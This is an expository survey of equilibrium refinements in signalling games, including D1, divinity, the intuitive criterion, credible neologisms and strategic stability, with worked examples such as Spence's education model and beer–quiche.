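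D1's inference is persuasive at one unit of education. If employers pay 2, only the middle type gains, so their belief matches who would want to deviate. Eső and Schummer (2009), in *Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria*, build a test on this idea. They look for a deviation that would benefit one set of types and no others, whatever the receiver believes about which type in that set deviated. They find that in monotonic games like Spence's, only the Riley outcome is immune to such deviations. Divinity also rejects the equilibrium at one unit. The low type is the least willing of the three to deviate, so employers can't raise its probability relative to the top type's. With these priors, the wage must then be at least 2.

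The inference is less convincing at 0.3 units. The low type would need a wage of 1.66 to deviate and the middle type only 1.51, so D1 again requires employers to be certain that the worker is the middle type and to pay 2. But at that wage the low type would get 1.7, well above its equilibrium payoff of 1.36. Employers would therefore rule out the low type even though their response would make the low type want to send the signal. D1 requires this certainty however small the gap between the two types' required wages. In this example, the equilibrium fails anyway because of the deviation to one unit.

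The Riley outcome, in which these types take 0, 1 and 3 units of education, passes D1. The low type is the most willing to take any amount between 0 and 1, so employers who see such an amount pay 1. The middle type is the most willing to take any amount between 1 and 3, so employers pay 2 there. At these wages, nobody gains by deviating.

### Cho and Sobel's theorem

Cho and Sobel extend this reasoning to *monotonic* games, in which all types rank the receiver's mixed best responses to a given signal in the same order. The sets of tempting responses are then nested, as they are with wages. If each response that tempts type t also makes some other type eager, the type easiest to tempt is eager at every one of those responses. So D1, universal divinity and NWBR keep the same equilibria. In almost all finite monotonic games, D1 also keeps exactly the outcomes that satisfy strategic stability.

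Monotonicity alone doesn't ensure a single outcome. For that, signals and responses must be able to vary continuously, up to some highest possible signal, and the game must satisfy these assumptions:

- Payoffs are continuous in the signal and the response.
- Every type prefers a higher response.
- The receiver has exactly one best response to each belief, and it is higher when the receiver thinks the sender's type is higher.
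- Single crossing holds, so higher types are more willing to send higher signals.

Under these assumptions, each type's payoff is the same in every equilibrium that passes D1, and different types can send the same signal only if it is the highest one possible.

1. Suppose type t′ sends m in equilibrium, and compare it with a lower type t at some higher signal m′. Type t could also have sent m, so its equilibrium payoff is at least what m would give it. Any response to m′ that makes up for this must, by single crossing, make type t′ strictly better off. D1 therefore rules out type t after m′.
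2. Now suppose several types share a signal below the maximum. The receiver's response reflects the presence of the lower types. If the highest type in the pool raises its signal very slightly, the receiver must rule out everyone below it, and the response jumps. The extra signalling costs almost nothing, so this type gains and the pool breaks up.
3. That leaves a unique set of payoffs, which Cho and Sobel build up from the lowest type. It chooses its favourite signal, given that the receiver will recognise it, unless it would do better to join all the higher types at the maximum. Each later type chooses the best signal that no lower type would copy, unless it too prefers the maximum. Once one type joins the pool there, so do all the types above it. The type on the borderline may randomise.
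4. Finally, they construct an equilibrium with these payoffs that passes D1. After each unused signal, the receiver attributes it to the type that would deviate for the least favourable response.

If there is only one kind of signal and each type has a single favourite signal level when the receiver knows its type, both the payoffs and the outcome are unique under D1. The outcome is the Riley outcome if the second-highest type would rather be taken for the lowest than send the maximum signal and be taken for the highest.

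The second step fails under the intuitive criterion, which rules out a type only if that type could not possibly gain by deviating. Single crossing guarantees only that the highest type in a pool is more willing than the others to raise its signal slightly.

Cho and Sobel warn against relying too heavily on the result, because the separating outcome depends on which types are possible but not on how common they are. Suppose all workers produce either 2 or 3. In the Riley outcome, a worker who produces 2 takes no education and gets 2. If one worker in a million produces only 1, the worker who produces 2 has to take one unit of education and gets 1.5. An economist who is unsure whether such workers exist can't be confident in either prediction.

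### Pooling at the highest signal

The proof breaks up a pool by having its highest type send a slightly higher signal, so it doesn't work when the pool is already at the maximum signal. Suppose that half the workers in the two-type education model are low types, and that nobody can take more than 0.4 units of education. The only outcome that passes D1 has everyone take 0.4 units and earn 1.5. After the cost of education, low types end up with 1.1 and high types with 1.3.

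Both types would get 1.5 if nobody took any education. But that equilibrium fails D1, because the high type needs a smaller wage rise to justify extra education. Employers would therefore assume that an educated worker is a high type and pay 2. When everyone takes the maximum of 0.4 units, the low type is more willing to take less, so employers assume that anyone who does is a low type. The intuitive criterion would not eliminate pooling at zero, because it rules out the low type only above half a unit, which is more than anyone can take. Here D1, the stricter test, rejects an outcome that both types prefer and selects pooling at the maximum.

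Cho and Sobel's example has two kinds of education, each limited to one unit, and three equally common types with productivity 1, 2 and k. If k is at most 2.5, all three types separate. As k rises further, the middle type begins to join the top type at the maximum, followed by the low type, and if k is above 6 all three pool there. They join because they gain more by sharing the top type's signal when that type is more productive.

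The same thing happens in a recent model of military deterrence. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) considers a state that knows whether it would fight to keep something a challenger wants. The state can signal its resolve by creating an *audience cost*, a penalty it suffers only if it backs down when challenged, for example by publicly staking its reputation on a threat. A resolved state never suffers the penalty because it would fight, but an unresolved state that bluffs suffers it whenever it is challenged.

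If the largest possible audience cost is too small to deter bluffing, full separation is impossible. In one set of values that Sawada and colleagues use, the disputed object is worth 0.8 to an unresolved state and the largest audience cost is 0.6. An unresolved state then has reason to bluff if bluffing deters the challenger at least 43% of the time. When the prior probability that the state is resolved is above about 0.82, both types choose the largest audience cost and the challenger learns nothing. Below that, the unresolved type bluffs only some of the time. D1 doesn't rule out pooling at the largest audience cost, because a resolved state has no higher signal to send.

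In the same paper, resolved and unresolved states do separate when they can instead burn money before any challenge, for example on military exercises. Under D1 and a rule that selects the best remaining equilibrium for the state, a resolved state spends just enough that an unresolved one would not imitate it. A given exercise costs both types the same, but a resolved state gains more from deterrence because it would otherwise have to fight a war. The types therefore separate because their benefits differ, rather than their costs as in Spence's model.

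### When a slightly higher signal doesn't help

A pool can also survive below the maximum signal if its highest type has no worthwhile way to stand out. Cho and Sobel note that this can happen when only a few signals are available. Suppose workers in the two-type model can take either no education or one full unit, and one worker in ten is a low type. Everyone gets 1.9 by pooling at zero. A high type with one unit would get only 1.5 even if employers recognised its type. Neither type could gain from education, so D1 doesn't restrict what employers would believe about a worker who had some. The separating equilibrium also passes D1, so D1 no longer selects a single outcome.

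*Universalization and the Origins of Fiscal Capacity* (2025) models citizens who infer a ruling elite's type from whether it chooses provision. If both types choose it and neither could gain by refusing, D1 again places no restriction on what citizens would infer from a refusal. The paper therefore has to set this belief by convention, and assumes that citizens would take the elite for the low type.

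AI assistance can create a similar gap between signals that are close together and signals that are worth sending. In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026), job applicants of high or low ability submit a written application, which they can improve by hand or with paid AI tools. They can also do a supervised work trial of limited length, in which AI doesn't help. Employers see the results but not how the applicants produced them.

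AI saves low-ability applicants more effort than it saves high-ability ones, so they start paying for it at a lower standard of application. Over some range, improving an application further therefore takes less effort for a low-ability applicant using AI than for a high-ability applicant still writing by hand. Single crossing fails in that range, so a slightly better application doesn't show that its author is more able, and high-ability applicants would have to submit a much better one to prove their ability. Vaccari finds that pooling passes D1 when submitting that much better application would cost high-ability applicants more than being recognised is worth, provided low-ability applicants are willing to bear the cost of meeting the shared standard.

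A further condition is that everyone in the pool must already be doing the longest possible work trial. The trial is much easier for high-ability applicants, so if a slightly longer one were possible, one of them could do it and D1 would require employers to conclude that this applicant had high ability. Allowing longer trials can therefore break up the pool, but some low-ability applicants may still imitate the high-ability ones while the rest reveal their low ability.

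When single crossing fails, D1 can even select a pooling equilibrium. Cho and Sobel discuss a model by Milgrom and Roberts in which a monopolist's output signals its costs to a possible competitor. Single crossing may not hold at high levels of output, and in some versions of the model the only equilibrium that passes D1 is a pooling one. The monopolist prefers it to every separating equilibrium, whatever its costs. However, not all of the theorem's assumptions are necessary. In some models of litigation, plaintiffs don't all rank the defendant's responses in the same order, yet D1 still selects a single outcome much like the one in the theorem.

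### Burned money and cheap talk

D1 also rules out much less when types want different things from the receiver. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) starts from Crawford and Sobel's standard model of cheap talk, in which the sender's type is a number t between 0 and 1. The receiver wants an action equal to t, and the sender wants a somewhat higher one. D1 has no effect on this game because the receiver can interpret any unused message the same way as one already in use. Following Austen-Smith and Banks, Kartik also lets the sender burn money, which costs every type the same.

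Suppose every type is equally likely, each wants an action 0.1 above its own t, and its loss is the square of the gap between the action it wants and the action it gets. In one equilibrium, the sender's messages carry no information, no type burns money, and the receiver always chooses 0.5. Type 0 would pay to move the action down towards 0.1, and type 1 would pay to move it up towards 1.1.

If the sender unexpectedly burns money, D1 can't rule out type 0 or type 1. Type 0 is the most willing to burn money if the receiver would respond with an action below 0.5, and type 1 is the most willing if the action would be above 0.5. The receiver may therefore think the two are equally likely and choose 0.5 again. Burning money then achieves nothing, so the equilibrium passes D1.

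Kartik proves that this holds more generally. If the lowest type wants an action below the one the receiver would choose on the prior alone, and the sender can burn only a small amount of money, every equilibrium outcome of the original cheap-talk game passes D1 with nobody burning anything. If even the lowest type wants at least the action the receiver would choose on the prior alone, the highest type is always the most willing to burn money, so D1 requires the receiver to attribute any burned money to it. This eliminates the equilibrium in which the sender reveals nothing and burns nothing. In the example, this second case arises only if the sender wants an action at least 0.5 above t, and with a gap that large, cheap talk alone couldn't convey anything.

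To get a sharper prediction, Kartik uses monotonic D1, a stronger test from work by Bernheim and Severinov. It requires that higher types burn at least as much money as lower ones and that the receiver never infer a lower type from a larger amount. It then applies D1 using only the responses that fit this pattern. As the amount the sender can burn shrinks towards zero, and under a regularity condition that most applications satisfy, only the most informative cheap-talk equilibrium remains. The selection comes from combining monotonicity with D1, since every cheap-talk outcome survives the monotonicity requirement on its own. Kartik admits that requiring higher types to burn at least as much may not be compelling when burning money is equally unattractive to every type.

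## The case from an implied speech

In *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, Cho and Kreps defended the intuitive criterion by imagining that the sender makes a speech along with an unexpected signal. The sender argues that only certain types could gain from the signal, so the receiver should believe the sender is one of them. Wolitzky calls such speeches "unmodeled", because nobody delivers them in the game. The receiver has to work out from the signal and the payoffs what a deviating sender would have argued.

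### What a surly sender would argue

Suppose the receiver expects both types to eat quiche, and a surly sender orders beer. The implied speech would go something like this:

> "You expected me to eat quiche. A wimp would have been happy to, because quiche and no duel are worth 3 to him. Beer would get him at most 2, even if you believed everything I'm telling you, so he would have no reason to order it and make this argument. I'm surly, so quiche gets me only 2, and beer will get me 3 if you accept my argument and don't duel."

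The argument is strong because a wimpish sender who ordered beer and persuaded the receiver would still end up worse off by 1. The receiver can calculate every step from payoffs that both players know, without having to trust the sender or guess how the sender expected the receiver to respond. As Peeters and Potters (1999) note in *Sender-Receiver Games*, beer indicates a strong type only indirectly, through those payoffs.

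The speech also explains why the intuitive criterion doesn't settle every belief. If two types could both gain from a signal, the sender can argue only that they are one of those two types. In the Riley outcome, for example, a high type who takes half a unit of education has no argument that a low type couldn't also use, so employers may still believe the worker is a low type.

### The speech that D1 would need

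In the settlement game, both types of defendant offer 5 in equilibrium, and the plaintiff would refuse 3. An innocent defendant who offers 3 would have to argue as follows:

> "I can gain from this offer only if you might accept it. If I'm innocent, court costs me 6, so the offer is worthwhile if the chance that you'll accept is above one in three. If I were negligent, court would cost me 11, and the chance would have to be above three in four. Any chance high enough to make the offer worthwhile if I were negligent would be more than high enough if I were innocent. So you should be certain that I'm innocent."

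The last step doesn't follow. The defendant has shown that an innocent person would make the offer more readily, but a negligent one could gain from it too. This supports the weaker conclusion that the offer shouldn't make the plaintiff think negligence more likely than before, which is roughly what divinity requires. Eső and Schummer see little intuitive reason for the receiver to put infinitely more weight on the type that gains "more often". Kreps and Sobel also call D1 less intuitive than the intuitive criterion.

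A negligent defendant could also make this speech. If it convinces the plaintiff, the plaintiff is certain to accept, and either type of defendant pays 3 instead of 5. By contrast, a wimpish sender who convinces the receiver by drinking beer is still worse off than in equilibrium.

The argument also fails if the two types expect different responses. A negligent defendant who thought the chance of acceptance was 80% would offer 3, while an innocent one who thought it was 20% would not.

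### What the speech takes for granted

The formal definitions contain some of the assumptions behind the speech, and leave the rest to interpretation.

| Assumption | What the definitions contain | What they leave to interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| The sender deviated on purpose | A comparison of payoffs | Why the receiver should rule out a slip |
| The receiver knows what each type wants | Payoffs that both players know | Nothing further |
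| Both players have the same equilibrium in mind | The equilibrium payoff u\*(t) as the benchmark | Why it is still the benchmark after a signal that nobody sends in that equilibrium |
| The receiver follows the argument | Beliefs that exclude certain types | How the receiver comes to exclude them |
| The sender counts on this | Payoffs from deviating, calculated using the restricted beliefs | Why the sender is confident enough to deviate |

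Whether an equilibrium survives can depend on whether employers think a deviation is deliberate. When one worker in ten is a low type and everyone pools at zero education, a high type can break the pool by taking 0.15 units. This raises its payoff from 1.9 to 1.925 if employers take the education as a deliberate signal that the worker is a high type. If they think it was a slip that either type was equally likely to make, they pay 1.9 and the high type gets 1.825.

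The benchmark is more controversial. As Kreps and Sobel note, these tests assume that a sender can count on its equilibrium payoff. Critics reply that if the equilibrium is suspect, nobody can take its payoffs for granted. For instance, a wimpish sender who thought that everyone was drinking beer would order beer to avoid standing out. A receiver who allows for this possibility can't be certain that a beer-drinker is surly, but may still think it likely enough not to duel.

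Eső and Schummer point out that some types may be better than others at working through the argument. An unexpected signal might then come mostly from the types who understand the argument, and the receiver would need a more detailed model to interpret it.

Both tests also compare each unexpected signal only with the equilibrium, but a type that wanted to deviate might have had a better deviation. *The epistemic spirit of divinity* (2022) replaces the informal story with explicit assumptions about what the players believe, and lets the receiver take these other deviations into account. The resulting solution concept is weaker than divine equilibrium, partly because the receiver can consider them.

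The definitions don't include the speech itself. This omission gives rise to the Stiglitz critique that the argument undermines itself once everyone can anticipate it. In *Justified Communication Equilibrium*, Clark and Fudenberg instead let the sender deliver the speech as a real message.

### Why neither test works on cheap talk

The surly sender's argument depends on the wimpish type disliking beer. If the sender can only send messages that don't directly affect payoffs, the payoffs become u(t, a) and v(t, a), and neither the intuitive criterion nor D1 can reject any equilibrium.

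To see why, suppose the receiver would respond to an unused message m in the same way as to m′, a message that some types send. Call this response α′.

- Any type that sends m′ would get exactly its equilibrium payoff from m. So m isn't equilibrium dominated for that type, and the intuitive criterion doesn't exclude it.
- D1 could exclude that type only if α′ made some other type strictly better off than in equilibrium. But the other type could have sent m′ and received α′ already, so its equilibrium payoff must be at least as high.

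Both tests therefore allow the receiver to hold the same belief after m as after m′. With that belief, α′ is a best response, and no type gains by sending m. Kreps and Sobel note that stricter tests derived from strategic stability fail for the same reason. Without costs or a shared language, a message has no natural meaning, so the receiver can interpret it any way.

Awkwardly, the intuitive criterion and D1 can both accept an equilibrium that leaves both players worse off, even when their interests are identical. A game from Peeters and Potters has two types and two actions. Both players get 1 if the action matches the type and 0 otherwise, and type 1 has probability 0.6. In one equilibrium the receiver ignores every message and always chooses action 1, so type 2 gets 0. Both players would benefit if type 2 could identify itself, but the equilibrium passes both tests.

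Peeters and Potters imagine that the available messages are "blue", "red" and "yellow". Type 1 could say "blue" and type 2 "red", or the other way round, and either convention is an equilibrium if the receiver understands it. The receiver can't work out from the payoffs which convention the sender is using. Because the two types are symmetric, charging for the messages wouldn't help.

### Farrell's credible neologisms

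Joseph Farrell's solution was to assume that the players already share a language. He set it out in a 1985 working paper, *Credible neologisms in games of communication*, and published it in 1993 as *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*. A *neologism* is a message that nobody sends in equilibrium but that both players would understand, such as "my type is in the set J", so the receiver only has to decide whether to believe it.

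Let a(J) be the receiver's best action after learning only that the type is in J, and assume for simplicity that there is just one. The neologism is credible if

J = { t : u(t, a(J)) > u\*(t) }.

For a neologism to be credible, the types that would gain if the receiver believed it must be exactly the types it describes. An equilibrium is *neologism-proof* if no set of types has a credible neologism.

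In the matching game's equilibrium where the receiver ignores messages, type 1 gets 1 and type 2 gets 0. If type 2 says "I am type 2" and the receiver believes this and chooses action 2, type 2 gets 1 instead. Type 1 would fall to 0 by saying the same thing, so the neologism is credible and the equilibrium is not neologism-proof. The equilibrium in which both types reveal themselves is neologism-proof because each type already gets 1.

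Some experimental evidence supports this reasoning. Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap‐talk games*, found that subjects played a fully revealing equilibrium more often when it was neologism-proof, and that the credibility of the neologism helped predict how senders deviated.

However, some games have no neologism-proof equilibrium. Peeters and Potters discuss the following game from Matthew Rabin's work. The two types are equally likely, and the sender's payoff is listed first.

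| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 2, 3 | −1, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Type 2 | −1, 0 | −2, 3 | 0, 2 |

A receiver who learns nothing chooses action 3, which gives each type 0. This is the only equilibrium outcome. If only type 1 identified itself, the receiver would infer that any other sender was type 2 and choose action 2 in response. Type 2 would then get −2, so it would rather pretend to be type 1 and get −1.

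In the game's only equilibrium outcome, the receiver always chooses action 3. "I am type 1" is then a credible neologism. If the receiver believes it, type 1 gets 2 instead of 0, while type 2 would get −1 by making the same claim. The outcome therefore isn't neologism-proof.

The same problem arises in Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk. Suppose again that types are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that each type wants an action 0.1 above its own. In the most informative equilibrium, the sender reveals only whether its type is above 0.3, and the receiver chooses 0.15 or 0.65. The highest types want an action above 0.65. If the sender says "my type is above 0.63" and the receiver believes it, the receiver chooses about 0.82. This benefits the types above 0.63 and no others, so the equilibrium fails.

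The uninformative equilibrium fails too, because types above about 0.53 can set themselves apart in the same way. According to the survey *Aggregative Approach to Cheap Talk Credibilty*, Farrell proved that no equilibrium is neologism-proof when types are evenly distributed and losses are quadratic, as they are in most applications of the model.

A type may also have more than one credible neologism to choose from, and its choice affects what the receiver should infer from each. Matthews, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite address this problem in *Refining Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (1991), which proposes three increasingly strict versions of the test. The tests apply to whole sets of speeches, so that different deviating types can distinguish themselves from each other.

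### Rabin's credible messages

Rabin's approach, in *Communication between rational agents* (1990), doesn't judge a message against the payoffs of a particular equilibrium. He assumes that people tend to tell the truth and believe what others tell them, but check whether the incentives make this sensible. The message "my type is in J" is credible if it meets two conditions:

1. Every type in J gets its best possible payoff when the receiver believes the message.
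2. The receiver's best action stays the same after allowing for types outside J that might also send the message.

The second condition lets a message be credible even if some senders use it to lie. Peeters and Potters give another of Rabin's examples, in which the two types are again equally likely.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 10, 10 | 0, 4 | 8, 0 |
| Type 2 | 6, 0 | 8, 0 | 0, 4 |

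If the receiver believes "I am type 1" and chooses action 1, type 1 gets 10, the most it can get. Type 2 may send the same message, because it gets 6 from action 1 and would get 0 if the receiver knew its type. But even if both types always send the message, action 1 gives the receiver 5 on average, compared with 2 from either alternative, so the receiver can safely act on the message without knowing whether it is true.

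In the earlier game with no neologism-proof equilibrium, "I am type 1" fails the second condition. Type 2 might say it to avoid action 2, and if both types say it, the receiver does better with action 3. Rabin therefore doesn't count the message as credible, and the equilibrium in which the receiver always chooses action 3 survives.

Roughly speaking, a *credible message equilibrium* is one in which no type could gain by sending a credible message. Rabin proved that every finite cheap-talk game has one. In some games, the concept still rules out equilibria in which the receiver ignores messages. The matching game is an example, because "I am type 2" gives type 2 its best possible payoff and type 1 has no reason to say it.

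Peeters and Potters consider Rabin's first condition too severe because it prevents communication in many examples where one would expect some. In the Crawford–Sobel example, all types above 0.63 would gain if the receiver believed them, but the highest types would prefer an action above 0.82, so the message isn't credible under Rabin's condition.

Blume (2022), in *Meaning in Communication Games*, guarantees existence in another way. He starts with an existing language and uses an iterative procedure, which he interprets as the sender's reasoning, to find a set of "language equilibria". Every sender-receiver game has at least one such equilibrium.

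### Credible deviations with costly signals

Eső and Schummer's test applies similar reasoning to costly signals. The sender doesn't say anything, but an unexpected signal can imply a claim that its type is in some set C. In the notation used for the intuitive criterion, C must satisfy

C = { t : min u(t, m, a) > u\*(t) }, with the minimum taken over a in BR(C, m).

The equality means that if the receiver accepts the claim, all the types in C, and only those, are sure to gain. If exactly one non-empty set satisfies the condition for some off-path signal, the equilibrium is vulnerable to a *credible deviation*.

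In their example, an employee decides whether to get an MBA. The employee is equally likely to be quantitative or not. Without an MBA, the employee and the employer each get 2. With one, the employer can promote the employee to head of human resources (HR) or chief financial officer (CFO), or give the employee a raise in the current job. The employee's payoff is listed first.

| Type | HR | CFO | Raise |
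|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | 0, 0 | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |
| Non-quantitative | 1, 5 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

In one equilibrium, neither type gets an MBA, because the employer would assume that anyone with an MBA was non-quantitative and move them to HR. The equilibrium passes the intuitive criterion, because either type would gain from an MBA if it led to a raise.

It also passes D1. If the employer were undecided between HR and a raise, a non-quantitative employee would get an MBA for an even chance of the raise, while a quantitative one would need a two-in-three chance. If the employer were undecided between a raise and the CFO job, a quantitative employee would always gain from an MBA, while a non-quantitative one would gain only if the raise were more than two-thirds likely. Each type is sometimes willing to deviate when the other isn't, so D1 excludes neither.

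But a quantitative employee can make a good case for being promoted to CFO. If the employer accepts the implied claim "I am quantitative", a quantitative employee gets 5 instead of 2, while a non-quantitative one gets 0. Neither type would claim to be non-quantitative, because that leads to HR. The vaguer claim "I could be either type" isn't safe for either type, since the employer might choose HR. Only the first claim is credible, so the equilibrium is vulnerable to it.

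Under Farrell's condition, an employer who heard the vaguer claim would instead apply the prior to the types in J, think the two types equally likely and give a raise, which benefits both. Sanford Grossman and Motty Perry's *perfect sequential equilibrium* uses the prior in a similar way for costly signals. Eső and Schummer find this inconsistent, because the employer has to ignore the fact that quantitative employees would do better to identify themselves. They therefore require a deviation to make the sender better off under every belief about the types in C.

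In monotonic games such as Spence's, the worst belief about any set of types is that the sender is the lowest of them. A credible deviation therefore exists if some type would gain if the receiver recognised it, and no lower type would gain by passing for it. The highest type in any pool can deviate credibly by choosing a high enough signal. In a separating equilibrium with excess education, some type can deviate credibly by choosing less education. Only the Riley outcome is immune to such deviations, because any signal that a type would prefer to its own if recognised would also tempt a lower type.

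Testing for credible deviations gives this result without D1's more doubtful inferences. In the three-type education example, there is no credible deviation to 0.3 units, because the low type would also gain if employers took the worker for the middle type. The equilibrium fails because there is a credible deviation to one unit, where the middle type can make a claim that the others wouldn't want to copy.

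The agreement with D1 depends on the sender being able to signal without limit. In the earlier two-type case, half the workers are low types and nobody can take more than 0.4 units of education. If both types pool at zero, the low type would gain from copying any level of education that the high type could use to identify itself. No deviation is therefore credible, so pooling at zero survives, although D1 rejects it in favour of pooling at 0.4.

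When types want different things from the receiver, credible deviations can also rule out equilibria that D1 allows. In another of Eső and Schummer's examples, the sender is either type 2 or type 5 and wants an action equal to its type. The receiver wants an action 2 below the sender's type and thinks type 5 has a probability of 0.9. If both types send the costless signal 0, the receiver chooses 2.7.

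D1 permits this because type 2 would accept a signalling cost to get a lower action and type 5 would accept one to get a higher action, so no response tempts both. But type 5 can identify itself by sending a signal with a small cost and get an action of 3, which type 2 wouldn't want. For a class of games like this one, Eső and Schummer prove that every equilibrium is vulnerable except the separating one with the lowest signalling costs.

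In some games, every equilibrium may be vulnerable to credible deviations, as with neologisms. Eső and Schummer therefore present credible deviations as a way to find weaknesses in an equilibrium, and don't expect the condition to select a single outcome in every game.

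## The case from stability, rational inference and imperfect observation

Cho and Kreps supported the intuitive criterion with a formal argument as well as the informal speech. According to Wolitzky, both they and Banks and Sobel presented their tests as consequences of strategic stability, Kohlberg and Mertens's 1986 requirement that equilibria withstand small mistakes. Later work derived the intuitive criterion from assumptions about what a receiver infers while still believing that the sender is rational. Another approach drops the assumption that the receiver always sees the signal, which makes off-path beliefs irrelevant.

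### Withstanding every pattern of mistakes

Suppose that each player in a finite game sometimes slips. A player who chooses the strategy σ ends up playing

(1 − δ)σ + δρ,

where δ is a small probability and ρ is a strategy that uses every available action at least occasionally. The players know about the slips and allow for them. Now take a closed set of Nash equilibria. The set is robust if, whatever the slips ρ, the game with slips has a Nash equilibrium as close as one likes to some member of the set, provided that slips are rare enough. In the definition that Cho and Sobel give, a set is *stable* if it is robust and contains no smaller closed set that is also robust.

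The definition refers to sets because different slips can require different responses to an off-path signal. For example, when both types drink beer, the receiver can duel a quiche-eater with any probability from one half to one without changing the outcome. Almost all finite signalling games have a stable set whose members all share one outcome, called a stable outcome. "Almost all" means that a game with randomly drawn payoffs has such a set with probability one.

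Pooling on quiche isn't stable. Suppose both types intend to eat quiche but each orders beer by mistake 1% of the time. Nine in ten beer-drinkers are then surly, so the receiver doesn't duel them. Surly senders then start ordering beer on purpose, which makes beer an even better sign of surliness. No equilibrium of the game with these slips is close to pooling on quiche.

Pooling on beer can adjust. Suppose that both types intend to drink beer but eat quiche by mistake 1% of the time. Most quiche-eaters would again be surly, and the receiver would leave them alone. But now it's the wimpish senders who have a reason to deviate, and each one who does so makes quiche look more suspicious. If they eat quiche 9% of the time in total, half of all quiche-eaters are wimpish and the receiver is willing to duel half of them. The wimpish type then gets 2 from either breakfast. As slips become rarer,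 so do these deliberate deviations, and the outcome approaches pooling on beer. (The receiver's own slips change the numbers slightly.)

Stability therefore supports the outcome that the intuitive criterion selects, but not the belief that the criterion requires. Under the criterion, the receiver must be certain that a quiche-eater is wimpish, but in this example the receiver thinks a quiche-eater is equally likely to be either type.

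### Why stable outcomes pass both tests

Cho and Sobel use a general condition for stability, which comes from the work of Banks and Sobel and of Cho and Kreps and holds in almost all finite signalling games. Let τ be a probability distribution over types that describes who sends an off-path signal m by mistake. An outcome is stable exactly when, for every such m and every possible τ, there is a belief

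μ = (1 − λ)τ + λν, with λ between 0 and 1,

and a mixed best response to μ that gives no type more than its equilibrium payoff. The distribution ν can include only types that this response leaves exactly indifferent, because only they would be willing to add deliberate deviations to the accidental ones.

It follows that an equilibrium outcome that fails the intuitive criterion isn't stable:

1. If the equilibrium fails at m, some type t would gain from m under every response that is optimal for a belief confined to S(m), the set of types for which m isn't equilibrium dominated.
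2. Choose a τ in which only types in S(m) send m by mistake.
3. Types outside S(m) would lose from m under any best response, so they are never indifferent and never deviate on purpose.
4. The receiver's belief is therefore confined to S(m), so t gains from m. No belief and response can meet the condition.

The same proof works for D1. If a response to the unused signal would make a type that D1 excludes indifferent about sending it, some other type would strictly gain by sending it. So when a response deters every type, the excluded type strictly prefers not to send the signal. If only the remaining types send it by mistake, the receiver's belief must be one that D1 allows. So in almost all finite signalling games, an equilibrium outcome that fails the intuitive criterion or D1 isn't strategically stable. Outside monotonic games, however, an equilibrium can pass D1 without being stable.

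The proof also shows how a definition about mistakes can agree with an argument about deliberate deviations. A stable outcome has to withstand every pattern of mistakes, including those in which only the types that could gain from a signal send it by mistake.

How much this should count against an equilibrium depends on how plausible the damaging mistakes are. Pooling on quiche withstands mistakes only if wimpish senders are at least nine times as likely as surly ones to order beer by mistake. That would be odd, because if the receiver duels beer-drinkers, the mistake lowers a wimpish sender's payoff by 3 and a surly sender's by only 1.

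The case against pooling in the education model is weaker. Suppose one worker in ten is a low type, everyone pools at zero, and the only alternative is 0.15 units of education. As before, nobody would deliberately choose 0.15 if both types slip equally often. Pooling fails only if high types make up more than 97.5% of those who slip, which requires a high type to slip more than four times as often as a low type. Stability rules out the equilibrium because this pattern is possible, regardless of how likely it is.

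Kohlberg and Mertens defined stability only for finite games, but education in Spence's model can take any value, as can warranties and prices in many other applications. Cho and Sobel therefore base their uniqueness theorem on restrictions on beliefs, which they also find easier to work with than stability. For models with continuous signals, the stability theorem supports the two tests only by analogy with finite versions of the game.

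### What a rational sender could have hoped for

*Forward induction* means treating an unexpected move as a deliberate choice and asking what the player could have hoped to gain from it. Suppose a player can leave and get 2, or stay and play a coordination game with a partner. Staying gets her 3 if both choose her favourite option, 1 if both choose her partner's favourite, and nothing if they choose differently. If she stays and chooses her partner's favourite, she gets at most 1, which is less than she would get by leaving. A partner who sees her stay should therefore expect her to choose her own favourite.

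In *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002) work out what players must believe for such arguments to hold. Their central idea is *strong belief*, in which a player is certain of a claim at the start and remains certain for as long as what they observe is consistent with it.

They derive the intuitive criterion from three assumptions about a given outcome:

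- The sender is rational, expects the responses to on-path signals that the outcome specifies, and is certain that the receiver is rational.
- The receiver is rational, initially expects the outcome, and strongly believes everything in the first assumption.
- The sender is certain that the receiver fits this description.

An equilibrium outcome passes the criterion exactly when each type could satisfy these assumptions and still send any signal it sends in that outcome.

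In the outcome where both types eat quiche, the receiver starts out certain that the sender is rational and expects to avoid a duel by eating quiche. If the sender then orders beer, this could be rational for a surly sender who hopes beer won't lead to a duel either, but not for a wimpish sender who expects quiche to be safe. Beer therefore fits the receiver's initial belief only if the sender is surly, so the receiver doesn't duel. A surly sender who foresees this orders beer, which contradicts the assumption that both types eat quiche.

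### Is the shared expectation already an interpretation?

The argument excludes the wimpish type only if the receiver assumes both that the sender is rational and that the sender still expects quiche to avoid a duel. A wimpish sender who thought that quiche would provoke a duel and beer wouldn't would expect a payoff of 1 from quiche and 2 from beer, and would rationally order beer.

A receiver who was certain that everyone would eat quiche must give up at least one belief on seeing someone order beer. Which types of sender the receiver then thinks might have ordered it depends on which beliefs the receiver gives up.

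| What the receiver stops believing | Who might have ordered beer |
|---|---|
| Only that the sender expected a duel after beer | Only a surly sender |
| Both that the sender expected a duel after beer and that the sender expected none after quiche | Either type |
| That the sender chose breakfast deliberately | Either type, in proportions that depend on how often each slips |

The intuitive criterion assumes that the receiver gives up only the belief about beer. In a passage that Battigalli and Siniscalchi quote, Cho and Kreps acknowledged that their criterion gives deviations a very specific meaning, "a conscious attempt to break that equilibrium". The receiver thus uses the shared expectation of the equilibrium to interpret the signal, but rationality does not require the receiver to keep that expectation.

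The expectation must also be limited to the signals that are sent. If the players took for granted that every rational sender expects a duel after beer, no rational sender could have ordered it. The receiver would have to conclude that a beer-drinker was irrational, and an irrational sender could be of either type. Battigalli and Siniscalchi avoid this by using a model that contains every belief the players could hold. They show that forward induction can fail in the coordination game if the model leaves some of them out.

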